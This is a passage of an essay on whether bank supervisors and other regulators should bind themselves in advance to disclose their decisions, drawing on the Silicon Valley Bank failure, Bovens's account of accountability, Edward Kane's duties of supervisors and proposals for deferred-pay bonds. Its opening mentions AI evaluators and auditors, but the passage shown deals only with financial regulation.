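# Commitments by Regulators and AI Evaluators to Disclose Their Own Decisions

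## How outsiders can judge the officials who judge others

Regulators, bank supervisors and public testing bodies judge the conduct of private firms, but they do much of this work in confidence, so outsiders often see too little to judge them. One proposed remedy is the self-binding disclosure commitment, in which an agency promises, before it decides, to release specified information about its own decisions and faces consequences if it does not. Most of the argument over such promises comes from financial supervision, where officials watch whether particular firms obey rules and act when they do not. The same question now arises for government AI evaluators and AI auditors. Government AI evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test AI systems for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. AI auditors are private bodies that check the claims or compliance of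 the companies that build those systems.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

On March 10, 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose parent company held about $212 billion in assets. Depositors had withdrawn over $40 billion the day before, and the bank's managers expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion that day. The failure cost the federal Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary of the inspector general's review on the website beSpacific.

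Examiners at the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, rated the bank's management "Satisfactory-2" from 2017 through 2021 and its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) "Strong-1" as late as May 2021. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

An outsider could conclude that SVB's examiners were careless, because the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017 and they kept rating it satisfactory. But the examiners may also have been at least partly unlucky, because the bank failed under a particular combination of rising interest rates and a slowing technology sector. If rates had stayed low, the same examinations might have passed for adequate work.

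The Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023. Its staff wrote that supervisors had been too deliberative and too slow to act, but called the root cause of the delays "difficult to ascertain". Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, described the review as a "self-assessment". The Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen confidential documents with it, which was a lot of disclosure by the standards of bank supervision.

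Barr's 2023 report on that year's bank failures, written for the Federal Reserve, put part of the blame on looser rules that followed a 2018 law and on a shift towards less assertive supervision. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that June that the report "was the product of one board member", according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. Bowman later took over Barr's post, and the Federal Reserve hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the failures again. The Federal Reserve's web page *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as internal, expedited and limited in scope.

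In September 2026, Bowman (2026) announced the first results of the Federal Reserve's review of supervision before the SVB collapse in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports the finding that staff knew or should have known of the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but held back because of a "culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could decide. On this account, the delay was not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, who left that post in October 2021. The Federal Reserve had not yet released the full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described the preliminary readout as an assessment of the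 conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the readout appeared to "rewrite history". A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website pointed out that she had voted for the rule that earlier reviewers blamed.

Nobody seriously disputes that the supervisors were slow, but there is disagreement about why. The cause matters because loose rules and timid supervisors need different remedies. Barr reviewed the institution whose supervision he led, and Bowman has her own vote to defend. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but it means a reader choosing between them has to check the underlying files, only some of which are public.

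The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is a small example of how hard it is for outsiders to judge officials. In an October 2026 speech, reported in The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said that examiners had issued 54 findings against SVB since 2019 and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks. Yet the 2023 reviewers list six findings on liquidity from November 2021 and one on interest-rate modelling from November 2022. Perhaps Bowman means that those findings dealt with the bank's models and procedures, not the exposure itself. Outsiders could check this if they had all 54 findings.

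### Accountability and its three parts

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, so the word is nearly useless for deciding whether a given official is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens proposed a narrower definition that many scholars of public administration have since used. An official is accountable to a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist, when the official must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. This report uses Bovens's definition.

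Accountability has three parts: information, questioning and consequences. Bovens includes consequences, which some scholars would leave out, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing out information without commitment. Bad publicity can be enough, without a fine or dismissal, and the consequence need not come from the forum questioning the official. An ombudsman, for example, may only be able to expose a fault and leave parliament to press the minister. *Regulating the Regulators* (Bird, 2011), a study of Australian financial regulators, draws a related distinction between "weak" mechanisms, which only oblige a regulator to explain, and "strong" ones, which bring some response when the regulator falls short.

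Openness alone is not accountability on this definition, since an agency can publish a great deal that no forum examines. But the other two parts depend on openness. Without the examination files, a senator questioning the head of bank supervision about SVB does not know which decision to ask about. Even if she guesses well and gets a fluent answer, she cannot tell whether it is true. Bird makes the same point about weak mechanisms in general, which mean little if the listener cannot tell a convincing explanation from an unconvincing one.

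Penalizing officials works no better. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". If no outsider can do that, a penalty will tend to fall on whoever held the post when the bank failed. That punishes bad luck as well as bad work, and it misses careless supervisors whose banks happen to survive.

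### Why supervisors are hard to observe

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), who knows more about the work and may want different things. For example, a car owner can see whether the car runs after a mechanic repairs it, but not whether the repair was needed. Bird describes regulators as agents of the government and ultimately of the public, with powers that few private agents have.

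Financial regulators make awkward agents because they have several principals at once. Hüpkes, Quintyn and Taylor, in *Accountability Arrangements for Financial Sector Regulators*, a 2006 pamphlet for the International Monetary Fund, list the legislature, the executive, the courts, the supervised firms, those firms' customers and the public at large. An official can please one of these while failing another. (Bovens would add that some forums, courts among them, are not principals at all: they judge the official without having delegated anything.)

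Principals mostly cannot write instructions tight enough to solve the problem. Bird counts 1.84 million companies and 4,883 licensed financial firms under the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, far more than it could inspect, so its officials must choose where to look. This freedom to choose among lawful decisions is called discretion. Legislatures grant it because they want these choices made by people with expertise and some distance from elections. An outside body that overrides those choices gives up part of what the agency was set up to provide.

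Outsiders can see how officials use their discretion more easily in rule-making than in supervision. A US agency that writes a rule must publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and leave a record that a court can review. Coglianese, Kilmartin and Mendelson, in *Transparency and Public Participation in the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2009), find this process relatively open by international standards, though they note that agencies often settle the substance before publishing the proposal. A supervisor's decision concerns one named firm and usually draws on its private data. In the United States, most of what results is confidential supervisory information, which covers what a bank supervisor learns or writes about a bank and must by rule keep from the public. Hüpkes and colleagues compare supervisors with central bankers setting interest rates, who have one numerical target and whose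 reasons soon lose their commercial sensitivity. Supervisors have several aims that are hard to measure, and their reasons can stay sensitive for years.

Outsiders also learn little from results alone, because good supervision usually produces no visible event. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year if it is carefully supervised and a 3 percent chance if it is carelessly supervised, and that an outsider initially thinks the two kinds of supervision are equally likely. If the bank fails, the outsider should raise the estimated chance of carelessness from 50 percent to 75 percent. Ten years without a failure would lower it only to about 45 percent.

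Now let the outsider read the examination file. Say that careful supervisors leave a well-reasoned file nine times in ten and careless ones three times in ten. One good file takes the estimate from 50 percent to 25, a much bigger step than a decade of quiet. (This assumes that a careless supervisor cannot cheaply fake a good file, which is not obvious.)

Published activity counts are not enough for outsiders to judge a regulator. Bird observes that a record number of enforcement actions may mean that a regulator is effective, or that it failed to persuade firms to comply. A high success rate in court may reflect skill or a habit of picking easy cases. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about triple the number at similar banks. Someone who had seen only that number in 2022 could have taken it for vigilant supervision.

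### Three kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" can refer to three different arrangements in debates about regulation, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The most familiar kind of disclosure is what regulators demand of firms. A bank, for example, publishes its accounts so that depositors and investors can judge it. Readers may find signs in these accounts of what the bank's supervisor missed, but the accounts do not show what the supervisor saw or decided.

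Laws also require regulators themselves to disclose information. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies propose rules, the Government in the Sunshine Act requires certain meetings to be open to the public, and the Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders request records. Bird notes that in Australia, a person affected by certain decisions can apply for written reasons. Legislatures set these terms and agencies comply, sometimes reluctantly.

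Finally, an agency can voluntarily promise disclosure. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2001 case at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews draft federal rules. An executive order already required the office to disclose certain contacts with outsiders. Its head published a memorandum promising in advance that the office would also disclose substantive meetings with outside parties about a rule under review, and substantive telephone calls with them that the head had initiated. The promise seems to have lacked a bond, which is something of value that the person who promises will lose if the promise is broken. Without a bond, a promise depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the office next.

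The SVB documents fit none of these descriptions well. No law required their release, and nobody had promised it. The Federal Reserve explained that, given the exceptional events, the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. Officials chose to release the files after the fact, when they already knew what was in them. Their decision lacked the obligation that Bovens's definition requires. An accountable official must feel obliged to come forward and is not free to give whatever account they like. Bovens allows that the obligation may be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but it has to exist before the official knows whether the account will be flattering.

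### What an agency can disclose

Coglianese and colleagues define transparency to include an agency's decisions and the reasons and evidence behind them. That suits rule-making, which ends in a published rule. For supervisors and evaluators, the definition also needs to include the criteria they apply, the dissent among them, their decisions not to act, and their errors. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review illustrates each of these.

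| What an agency can disclose | What it would have meant at SVB |
|---|---|
| Criteria: the standards and measures officials apply | Examiners of mid-sized banks commonly used the ratio of "core" deposits to assets. SVB looked stable on it, although large uninsured accounts made up much of the total. |
| Evidence: what officials knew, and when | From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. |
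| Decisions: the ratings, findings and orders themselves | Examiners rated liquidity "Strong-1" in May 2021. |
| Reasons: why officials decided as they did | In November 2021 staff doubted that they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating they had given in July. |
| Dissent: who disagreed, and on what grounds | Regional supervisors typically sought consensus with Washington before changing a rating. A record of dissent would name anyone who wanted to move sooner. |
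| Decisions not to act: steps officials considered, or should have considered, and did not take | Examiners noted interest-rate weaknesses in successive yearly examinations but passed them on only as advisories or spoken remarks. |
| Errors: mistakes officials have since recognised | Supervisors accepted SVB's description of a stress-test shortfall as "operational". It was in fact a breach of a liquidity regulation and called for an order to fix it at once. |

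Decisions not to act are probably the hardest of these to disclose, and in the SVB case they mattered most. A downgrade produces a letter, but when nobody proposes a downgrade there may be no document at all. The 2023 reviewers found no sign that anyone had discussed lowering SVB's management rating before the end of 2021. An agency that wants outsiders to see its inaction must first create a record of it, for instance by having examiners write down each year why they left a rating unchanged.

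### Who wants disclosure, and who does not

Writers take several positions on whether officials should disclose more of this, and some hold more than one. The economist Edward Kane argued that officials owe disclosure to the public as a duty of office. Hüpkes and colleagues stress the benefit to officials themselves, since an agency that explains its actions builds a reputation that leads the public to give it the benefit of the doubt in controversial cases. Those who expect little from voluntary disclosure want outsiders to compel it through freedom of information law, the courts or legislative inquiry. Warren's call for an independent investigation into how the Federal Reserve came to hire Starling is an example.

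Defenders of confidentiality answer that supervision would work less well in the open. Coglianese and colleagues, who generally favour openness, warn that officials who expect an audience may dissent less and criticise themselves less, and that firms may stop volunteering information. Bird thinks accountability has diminishing and eventually negative returns for a regulator, partly because explaining takes time away from the work. Hüpkes and colleagues accept that news that a bank was forced to take corrective action could shake confidence even years later, but they still want supervisory decisions and the reasoning behind them to become public record by default, long afterwards if necessary.

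## The argument that disclosure is a duty of office

The claim that officials owe disclosure to the public comes mainly from Edward Kane, an economist at Boston College who wrote for decades about bank failures and government guarantees for banks. Kane treats disclosure as a duty supervisors owe to the people who employ them, much as a bookkeeper owes a client honest books. Most defenders of openness instead recommend it for its effects, such as a better reputation for the agency.

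### The four duties of a supervisor

Kane (2008), in *Regulation and Supervision*, argues that supervisors exist because rules that cost firms money tempt them to cheat, and somebody has to watch for violations and act on them. Kane compares banks to drivers, who expect the police to tolerate something faster than a posted limit of 55 miles an hour and drive accordingly. Banks learn their supervisors' habits in the same way. Gaps in enforcement create a second, unpublished set of rules that even the banks partly have to guess. An outsider who reads only the rulebook therefore does not know what the rules are in practice.

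Kane then draws on the common law and on a tradition in ethics that he calls the Commonsense School. Both hold that when one party delegates authority to another, the two owe each other loyalty, competence and care. Applied to supervisors, this gives four duties to the community:

- **Vision:** supervisors should keep adapting their surveillance as firms find new ways to disguise rule-breaking.
- **Prompt corrective action:** they should stand ready to discipline a rule-breaker whenever they observe a violation.
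- **Efficient operation:** they should do their work at minimum cost.
- **Conscientious representation:** they should be prepared to put the community's interest ahead of their own.

Supervisors may see a problem and still fail at their job, much as a referee can see every foul but go easy on a club that might offer work next season. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners met the duty of vision at least partly, since they noticed the bank's interest-rate weaknesses, but their mild response looks like a failure of prompt corrective action. If they held back to protect their own careers, they also failed at conscientious representation, but the published documents don't establish whether they did.

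### From the duties to a promise

Kane links these duties to disclosure in one sentence. Supervisors committed to conscientious representation, he writes, "would bond themselves to disclose enough information about their decisionmaking" for the community to hold them accountable if they neglected or abused their duties. He then adds that existing institutions do not hold supervisors strongly accountable.

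The argument leaves out some intermediate steps, which have to be filled in. The community usually cannot see whether supervisors are meeting their duty to it. A supervisor who puts the community first would want it to be able to find out, even when the news is bad for the supervisor. But good intentions on taking office are weak evidence of what the same person will do once there is a mistake to hide. A promise alone therefore gives the community little assurance, so the supervisor adds a bond.

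The weakest step in the argument is from putting the community first to wanting it informed. If publishing a bank's poor rating would start a run that ruined its depositors, the duty of conscientious representation would require the supervisor to keep quiet. So the duty to disclose that Kane describes depends on the effects of disclosure, which reflection on the nature of office cannot establish.

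The argument still shifts the burden of proof to officials who want to stay silent. The official who would be embarrassed by disclosure is usually the one who decides whether silence serves the public or the official, which is a good reason to set the terms of disclosure early.

### How Kane's wording changed

Kane had worked on the ethics of regulation for at least a decade before he wrote that sentence. The abstract of his *Ethical Foundations of Financial Regulation* (1997) contrasts two theories of why governments regulate finance. Public-benefit theories assume that a well-intentioned government will use its discretion for the common good. Agency-cost theories start from conflicts of interest, including those between regulators and taxpayers. The abstract already treats regulators as having their own interests, but it does not mention a duty to disclose.

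*Using Deferred Compensation to Strengthen the Ethics of Financial Regulation* (Kane, 2002) proposed that top regulators leave part of their pay in a fund they could lose, as a bond on their overall performance. The 2008 sentence used the language of bonding for disclosure in particular.

In 2011 Kane made accountability a fifth, overarching duty that applies to the other four. He derived it by asking what a perfectly virtuous supervisor would do. In 2008 disclosure had followed from accepting one duty among several, but under the 2011 version a supervisor who had done everything else well would still owe an explanation.

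*Unpacking and Reorienting Executive Subcultures of Modern Finance* (Kane, 2015) returned to four duties but changed two of them. Efficient operation became "least-cost resolution", a duty for supervisors to deal cheaply with the insolvencies they fail to prevent. Conscientious representation became "truth-telling", a duty to keep voters and taxpayers informed about what regulatory strategies actually cost and who pays.

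Truth-telling in this sense differs somewhat from the disclosure Kane described in 2008. An agency could publish an honest yearly estimate of what its leniency costs taxpayers without revealing who decided to leave a failing bank alone, or publish every examination file without adding up the cost. The 2008 version is more useful for judging officials because it concerns their decisions, while the 2015 version is better for judging the policy they carry out.

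### How much disclosure is enough

"Enough information" is vague. In 2011 Kane made it more definite by saying that officials should release the information they reviewed, either at once or eventually.

This standard is attractive because it protects officials from hindsight, since outsiders would judge a decision by the information officials had when they made it. It also allows delay, so an agency can accept the duty without publishing a bank's problems while they are still dangerous.

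But an agency that has to release only what it reviewed can protect itself by reviewing less. It can avoid releasing an awkward figure, for example, by never asking the bank for it. Kane himself complained in 2015 that missing data gives regulators a ready excuse for inaction, because it lets them replace the question "Who should have known?" with "How could we have known?" The standard therefore works well for prompt corrective action, where officials had the evidence and didn't act on it, but badly for vision, where the complaint is that they never looked.

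Part of the remedy is to require officials to produce certain information. Kane wanted regulators to measure explicitly what government guarantees to large banks cost. He and two co-authors had estimated the quarterly dividend that large banks should have paid American taxpayers between 1974 and 2010 for backing them. Such estimates depend heavily on the model, but a supervisor who must publish one every quarter cannot easily claim later that no one could have seen the exposure.

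### Kane's charges over the 2007–2009 crisis

Kane's test for a self-serving agency is how it treats limits and embarrassing facts. He thought the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury did badly on this test over the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The account that follows is his, and the officials concerned reject much of it.

Before the crisis, banks had bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and sold them on. Kane argued that supervisors left accountants and credit-rating firms to judge the risk, although both had obvious conflicts of interest and the rating firms had been slow to downgrade in past downturns. In his terms, supervisors outsourced the duty of vision without obtaining an adequate bond from those who took it on. He also faulted them for not making banks hold capital against the losses that came back to them when the securities went bad.

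Kane pointed out in 2015 that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had found ways around legal restrictions on their power to bail out firms, and that Congress then portrayed them as heroes. He thought this would encourage their successors to do the same. Former officials said that the bailouts had been necessary to avoid a worldwide meltdown and had "made money for taxpayers". Kane replied that nobody could prove they had been necessary, and he rejected the comparison with a profitable loan because no private lender would have offered such firms money on those terms. At his harshest, he called the pursuit of these guarantees "theft by safety net" and counted complicit supervisors among the criminals.

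The agencies' actions are fairly well documented, but their motives are much less certain. Kane used a method from cultural anthropology to infer unspoken norms, such as a belief that it is acceptable to help a troubled bank hide its losses. He conceded in a footnote that such methods are "highly personal" and that the best available check is whether other people would reach similar conclusions. His point about proof also applies to his own argument, since nobody can show that refusing to rescue the insurer AIG would have been cheaper.

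Much of this behaviour may have a more charitable explanation, that officials kept quiet about weak banks for fear of starting a run. Kane himself says they worry about being accused of starting one. A supervisor who wants to protect depositors and one who wants a job at a bank could both delay. Outsiders could not tell which motive was behind the delay, but records of the supervisors' deliberations might show it. So one can doubt Kane's verdict on these officials and still accept his argument that they should have had to disclose their reasoning.

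His test gives a mixed result for the Federal Reserve's conduct after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed released documents with ratings that made its own examiners look foolish, which a purely self-serving agency would not have done. But it chose to release them after the failure, when silence would also have been embarrassing.

### Who would offer the bond

The perfectly virtuous supervisor is an odd basis for a theory of bonds, because a bond would add nothing for an official who would disclose everything the public ought to have without any threat of loss. A bond could change what a self-serving official discloses, but that official will not offer one, so it seems that only officials who do not need to make Kane's promise are willing to make it.

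One could soften this by saying that real officials mostly mean well but know that they or their successors may be tempted later. Whether such officials would gain by letting others watch them is a question about self-interest, not duty. Another difficulty is that outsiders cannot see whether an official is virtuous, so even a perfect one might post a bond to give them a reason to believe the promise.

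Kane wanted the duties written into officials' oaths, pay and reporting rules, rather than relying on either reply. In 2008 he described the policy problem as designing employment contracts that would make it in supervisors' own interest to act when important banks weaken. Legislators would ask what a virtuous supervisor would agree to, then require everyone who takes the job to agree to it.

This is a sensible answer, but it changes the remedy. If a legislature writes the terms, disclosure is no longer quite the agency's own promise, though individuals still choose whether to take the post. Kane keeps some of this element of choice, since he speaks of authorities "accepting" a scheme that exposes them to the delayed effects of their mistakes.

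It also shifts the problem from regulators to politicians, who on Kane's account are a large part of what goes wrong. They press banks to lend to favoured sectors, and the banks expect lenient supervision in return. The same politicians would have to write contracts that penalise lenient supervision. Kane thought that major reforms usually come only after large crises, when voters stop believing that the system works. If he is right, politicians will rarely have the chance to impose such terms, and when they do, they will also be busy assigning blame.

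### Deferred pay as a bond

Kane's most developed remedy is to have financial supervisors put part of their pay at risk, as a bond. William Dudley, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later proposed much the same for bankers. In 2014 he suggested that financial executives leave part of their pay at risk for years, so that they would care about the long-term health of their firms. NYU's *An Alternative to Clawbacks*, which describes Dudley's proposal, compares this kind of bond to a tenant's security deposit.

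Kane's scheme has four steps:

1. The government holds back part of a top regulator's pay in a fund that the regulator can forfeit.
2. Someone measures the agency's performance over several years, by the long-run net benefit it brings to society.
3. Someone verifies that measurement.
4. The regulator receives the money if the results are good and loses some or all of it if they are not.

The long period matters because lenient supervision looks good at first. Banks grow and nobody complains. The losses may come after the responsible official has left, and a fund that stays at risk after they leave gives them a reason to care about those losses.

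Measurement is the hard part, so Kane suggested starting with the heads of deposit-insurance agencies. These agencies sell a guarantee that depositors will get their money back. Private firms sell comparable guarantees, and reinsurers will take on some of the risk for a price. If that price rises sharply, the agency has probably let its exposure grow. The work of a consumer-protection regulator, for example, has no comparable market price.

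At the invented failure rates used earlier, 1 percent a year under careful supervision and 3 percent under careless supervision, the chance of at least one failure over five years is about 5 percent with care and 14 percent without it. If the supervisor forfeits the fund whenever the bank fails, carelessness raises the chance of losing it by only about 9 percentage points. If carelessness is worth $100,000 to the supervisor, perhaps through a better job later, the fund would have to hold about $1.1 million to offset that gain. About one careful supervisor in twenty would still lose the fund through bad luck.

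A bond on disclosure could be much smaller. It is easy to check whether an agency released a file by the promised date, and a supervisor who releases it is unlikely to lose the bond by accident. If concealment is worth $100,000 and breaking the promise almost always forfeits the bond, a bond slightly larger than $100,000 would be enough. This is an advantage of the 2008 idea over the 2002 one, although an official could keep the promise by releasing a file with very little in it.

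Deferred pay without disclosure might make concealment worse. A regulator who is one year away from collecting has a strong reason to keep a weak bank open and hide its condition until the money arrives. Kane's verification step is meant to prevent this, but the verifier needs access to the agency's files.

Later proposals changed who holds the stake and what it depends on. *Pay for Regulator Performance* (2011), by the legal scholars Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, applied the idea to ordinary bank examiners. An examiner would receive "phantom" shares and debt of the bank, which are payments that follow the value of those securities without conferring ownership. Most of the mix would be debt, presumably because lenders lose when a bank fails and gain little when a gamble pays off. A separate bonus would depend on when the examiner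 decided to shut a bank down. An article on the same proposal for the Cato Institute noted that three federal banking agencies had already paid nearly $20 million in bonuses between 2003 and 2006, though these were only "ostensibly" tied to performance.

The economist Rasmusen (2011) called the Henderson and Tung paper good but incomplete because it did not separate examiners from their agency's policy. He asked whether examiners could have done anything under their instructions even if they had known exactly how risky banks were in 2007. The question also applies to Silicon Valley Bank, where regional supervisors typically sought consensus with Washington before changing a rating. Penalizing an examiner for a superior's decision would be unfair and would not change the decision. Kane's 2002 scheme avoids this problem by targeting top officials, though in 2008 he also wanted some way to bond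 staff for the care they take in their work. The agency would have to disclose who made each decision before anyone could bond the right person.

Wall (1997) proposed giving outside investors a financial stake in how well the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, manages its risks. The FDIC would sell them notes, suspend interest if its insurance fund needed a loan from the Treasury, and end interest if taxpayers had to cover losses. The price of the notes would give the public a rough indication of how well investors thought the FDIC was managing its risks. But officials would lose nothing directly if the price fell, so the proposal gives investors a reason to monitor the FDIC more than it constrains the officials who run it.

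### Whether an official is a trustee

Kane's duties of loyalty, competence and care come from private relationships. By 2015 he had made the comparison explicit, describing taxpayers' support for large banks as a portfolio of trust funds and regulators as the trustees. He suggested that carefully recruited private citizens might serve beside them as co-trustees. He expected this arrangement to lead officials to judge regulatory performance by its effect on the value of the taxpayers' stake.

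Critics of fiduciary theories of office, which treat officials as a kind of trustee, object that officials differ from trustees in the most important respects. A private trustee looks after particular property for particular people, and a court can ask whether a decision served them. A bank supervisor serves depositors, borrowers, taxpayers and others whose interests conflict. Tighter supervision may protect taxpayers but leave a small firm without a loan. The supervisor cannot decide what to do just by being loyal to all of them. Kane partly concedes this point in 2008, writing that the common good "cannot be observationally defined".

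Kane would presumably reply that taxpayers are the relevant beneficiaries, because they bear losses they never agreed to bear. This gives the trustee something to protect and a number to watch. But it settles by definition how much risk to taxpayers is worth accepting for cheaper credit, which voters dispute. Kane's own standard for good policy requires both efficiency and a preferred distribution of costs and benefits, and valuing a trust fund won't show which distribution people prefer.

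The trustee comparison also supports disclosure less than it appears to. Beneficiaries can generally demand accounts of the trust's property, but English courts have long held that trustees need not give their reasons for a discretionary decision. Outsiders most want to know a supervisor's reasons, so an argument based on trust law may justify withholding them.

Self-government is probably a better foundation for the duty to disclose. Supervisors use public power, and citizens cannot direct or correct its use if they don't know about it. This argument does not require a single beneficiary or an agreed measure of the common good. People who disagree about how strict supervision should be have the same claim to know how strict it is.

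Political philosophers have noted that self-government also justifies some concealment. Citizens may want policies that work only if parts of them stay hidden, such as surprise inspections, which are useless if the inspector publishes the schedule. They can also decide that a bank should be able to hand over its customers' records without the records becoming public. Denying citizens these choices in the name of their right to know would give them less control over their government.

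Self-government rules out secrecy that citizens never had a chance to accept or reject. Citizens should be able to learn what categories of information an agency withholds, for how long and on what grounds, even when they cannot see the information itself. They also need enough evidence afterwards to judge whether the secrecy was worthwhile. This standard does not require agencies to release all their files immediately, but it is stricter than trusting a conscientious official to decide alone what the public is better off not knowing.

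## Why officials might bind themselves, and what would hold them to it

Kane's argument from duty is incomplete, because a perfectly virtuous supervisor does not need a bond and a selfish one will not offer it. Most officials are probably somewhere in between. They would like more power and less work, but they can still have a selfish reason to promise disclosure, because people are more willing to trust an official with power when they can observe that official.

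### Why it can pay to be observed

A ruler who can't be held to promises has trouble getting voluntary cooperation. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* gives the example of the Stuart kings of England, who inherited large debts and borrowed partly through "forced loans". The Crown borrowed £111,891 this way in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. No one could make the Crown repay on time, so lenders who knew this had little reason to lend voluntarily.

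In *Accountability and Authority*, the political scientist John Ferejohn (1999) made a related argument about democratic officials. In his model, officials compete for discretion by offering to make themselves easier to monitor. Citizens who can easily check what officials do with money and authority will give them more of both, so more transparent governments should also grow larger.

The evidence for this model is thin. When the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule wrote *The Credible Executive* (2007), they knew of only one relevant study, on budget transparency in the American states, and it gave mixed support. Political competition seemed to affect how open a state was about its budget, but the researchers cautioned that some of the apparent causes might be spurious.

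Ferejohn wants some officials to follow public opinion more closely than others. Citizens may want judges to answer to someone, to prevent corruption and partisanship, without wanting verdicts to follow the polls. Bank supervisors are in a similar position. Disclosure would give outsiders the wrong sort of control if it let politicians press for gentle treatment of a local bank. That is one reason to release a file only after the decision.

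### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An official can receive a wide mandate, worth 5 to the official, or a narrow one, worth 1. Careful work takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2. Neglect brings a loss of 10 if outsiders see it and no loss otherwise, so if they see it with probability p, the expected loss is 10p. The official therefore does at least as well by being careful when 10p is at least 2, or when outsiders have at least a 20 percent chance of seeing neglect.

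| Mandate and chance of seeing neglect | Official's payoff from neglect | Official's payoff from care |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, p = 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wide, p = 0.05 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Narrow, p = 0.3 | −2 | −1 |
| Wide, p = 0.3 | 2 | 3 |

In a secretive agency, where p is 0.05, the official neglects the work under either mandate. The public foresees this and grants only the narrow mandate, so the official gets 0.5.

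Now suppose the official commits to disclosure, which raises p to 0.3. Neglect then carries an expected loss of 3, so the official does better by taking care. The public foresees this too and grants the wide mandate, and the official receives 3. The public gets careful work even if the official has no public spirit.

If the official can return to the old secrecy after receiving the wide mandate, with p at 0.05 again, neglect yields 4.5, which is 1.5 more than keeping the promise. A public that expects this will not grant the wide mandate. So being able to break the promise leaves the official worse off, and the official gains from making it only if breaking it would carry a penalty of more than 1.5.

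Concern for reputation might lead officials to keep the promise. Suppose the public notices a broken promise and grants only the narrow mandate in every later year. The official then earns 4.5 once and 0.5 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for keeping the promise. An official who expects to stay for a long time will keep it, provided next year's payoff counts for more than three-eighths as much as this year's. But an official about to retire has no later payoffs to lose. The threat also fails if the legislature rarely revisits the agency's powers.

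Self-interest has other limits as a motive. The official in the example needs to raise p only to 0.2 to win the wide mandate and gains nothing by offering more. Promising first is also risky, because if p rises to 0.3 and the public grants the narrow mandate anyway, the official does worse than by staying secretive, with a best payoff of −1. Officials therefore have good reason to negotiate their powers and their disclosure terms together.

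### Telling careful officials from careless ones

Posner and Vermeule, writing about American presidents, consider what happens when the public does not know an official's motives. A president with bad motives can make the same speeches as one with good motives, so voters who cannot check the facts may withhold power from both. Posner and Vermeule think the risk of withholding power from a good president is as serious as the risk of trusting a bad one, and that legal scholars have mostly neglected the first risk.

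Posner and Vermeule give the example of President Clinton, who ordered missile strikes on targets in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Three days before the strikes, Clinton had admitted on television to an affair with Monica Lewinsky. Opponents accused him of wanting a distraction, and according to Posner and Vermeule, these doubts about his motives made it harder for him to act against al-Qaeda.

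The proposed solution is for a well-motivated president to do something that an ill-motivated one would lose more by doing. A promise of transparency can work this way, because a president who cannot admit his real reasons in front of witnesses, or tell subordinates to act on them, gives up more by letting others watch.

Suppose the worked example also includes a careless official, for whom taking care lowers the payoff by 6 instead of 2, perhaps through lack of skill. If a promise of p = 0.3 is enough to win the wide mandate, the careless official will make the same promise, neglect the work and get 2, which is more than the 0.5 from secrecy and the narrow mandate. The careless official will prefer secrecy and the narrow mandate only when p is above 0.45. A careful official who wants to stand out therefore has to promise more disclosure than it takes to keep them careful.

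Posner and Vermeule accept that transparency has drawbacks, since officials with an audience may posture or settle on a position too early. An ill-motivated president can use these drawbacks as an excuse to refuse transparency, so a president who accepts it anyway is probably well motivated. A refusal is much weaker evidence of a president's motives, because a well-motivated president may sincerely think the drawbacks are too great.

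Posner and Vermeule put more trust in a review that a president promises beforehand than in one he accepts later. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine the faulty intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. They ask whether he would have been more credible if he had appointed one before the invasion and publicly promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. A commission appointed afterwards may lead the public to expect that the president will accept another one next time, but it does not commit him to that. Likewise, the Federal Reserve released documents after Silicon Valley Bank failed, but that does not commit it to doing so after another failure.

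The argument probably applies less well to bank supervisors than to presidents. A president faces elections and needs Congress to fund many of his plans. The head of a supervision department may keep the same legal powers for decades, whether or not anyone trusts her.

### Why agencies limit themselves in practice

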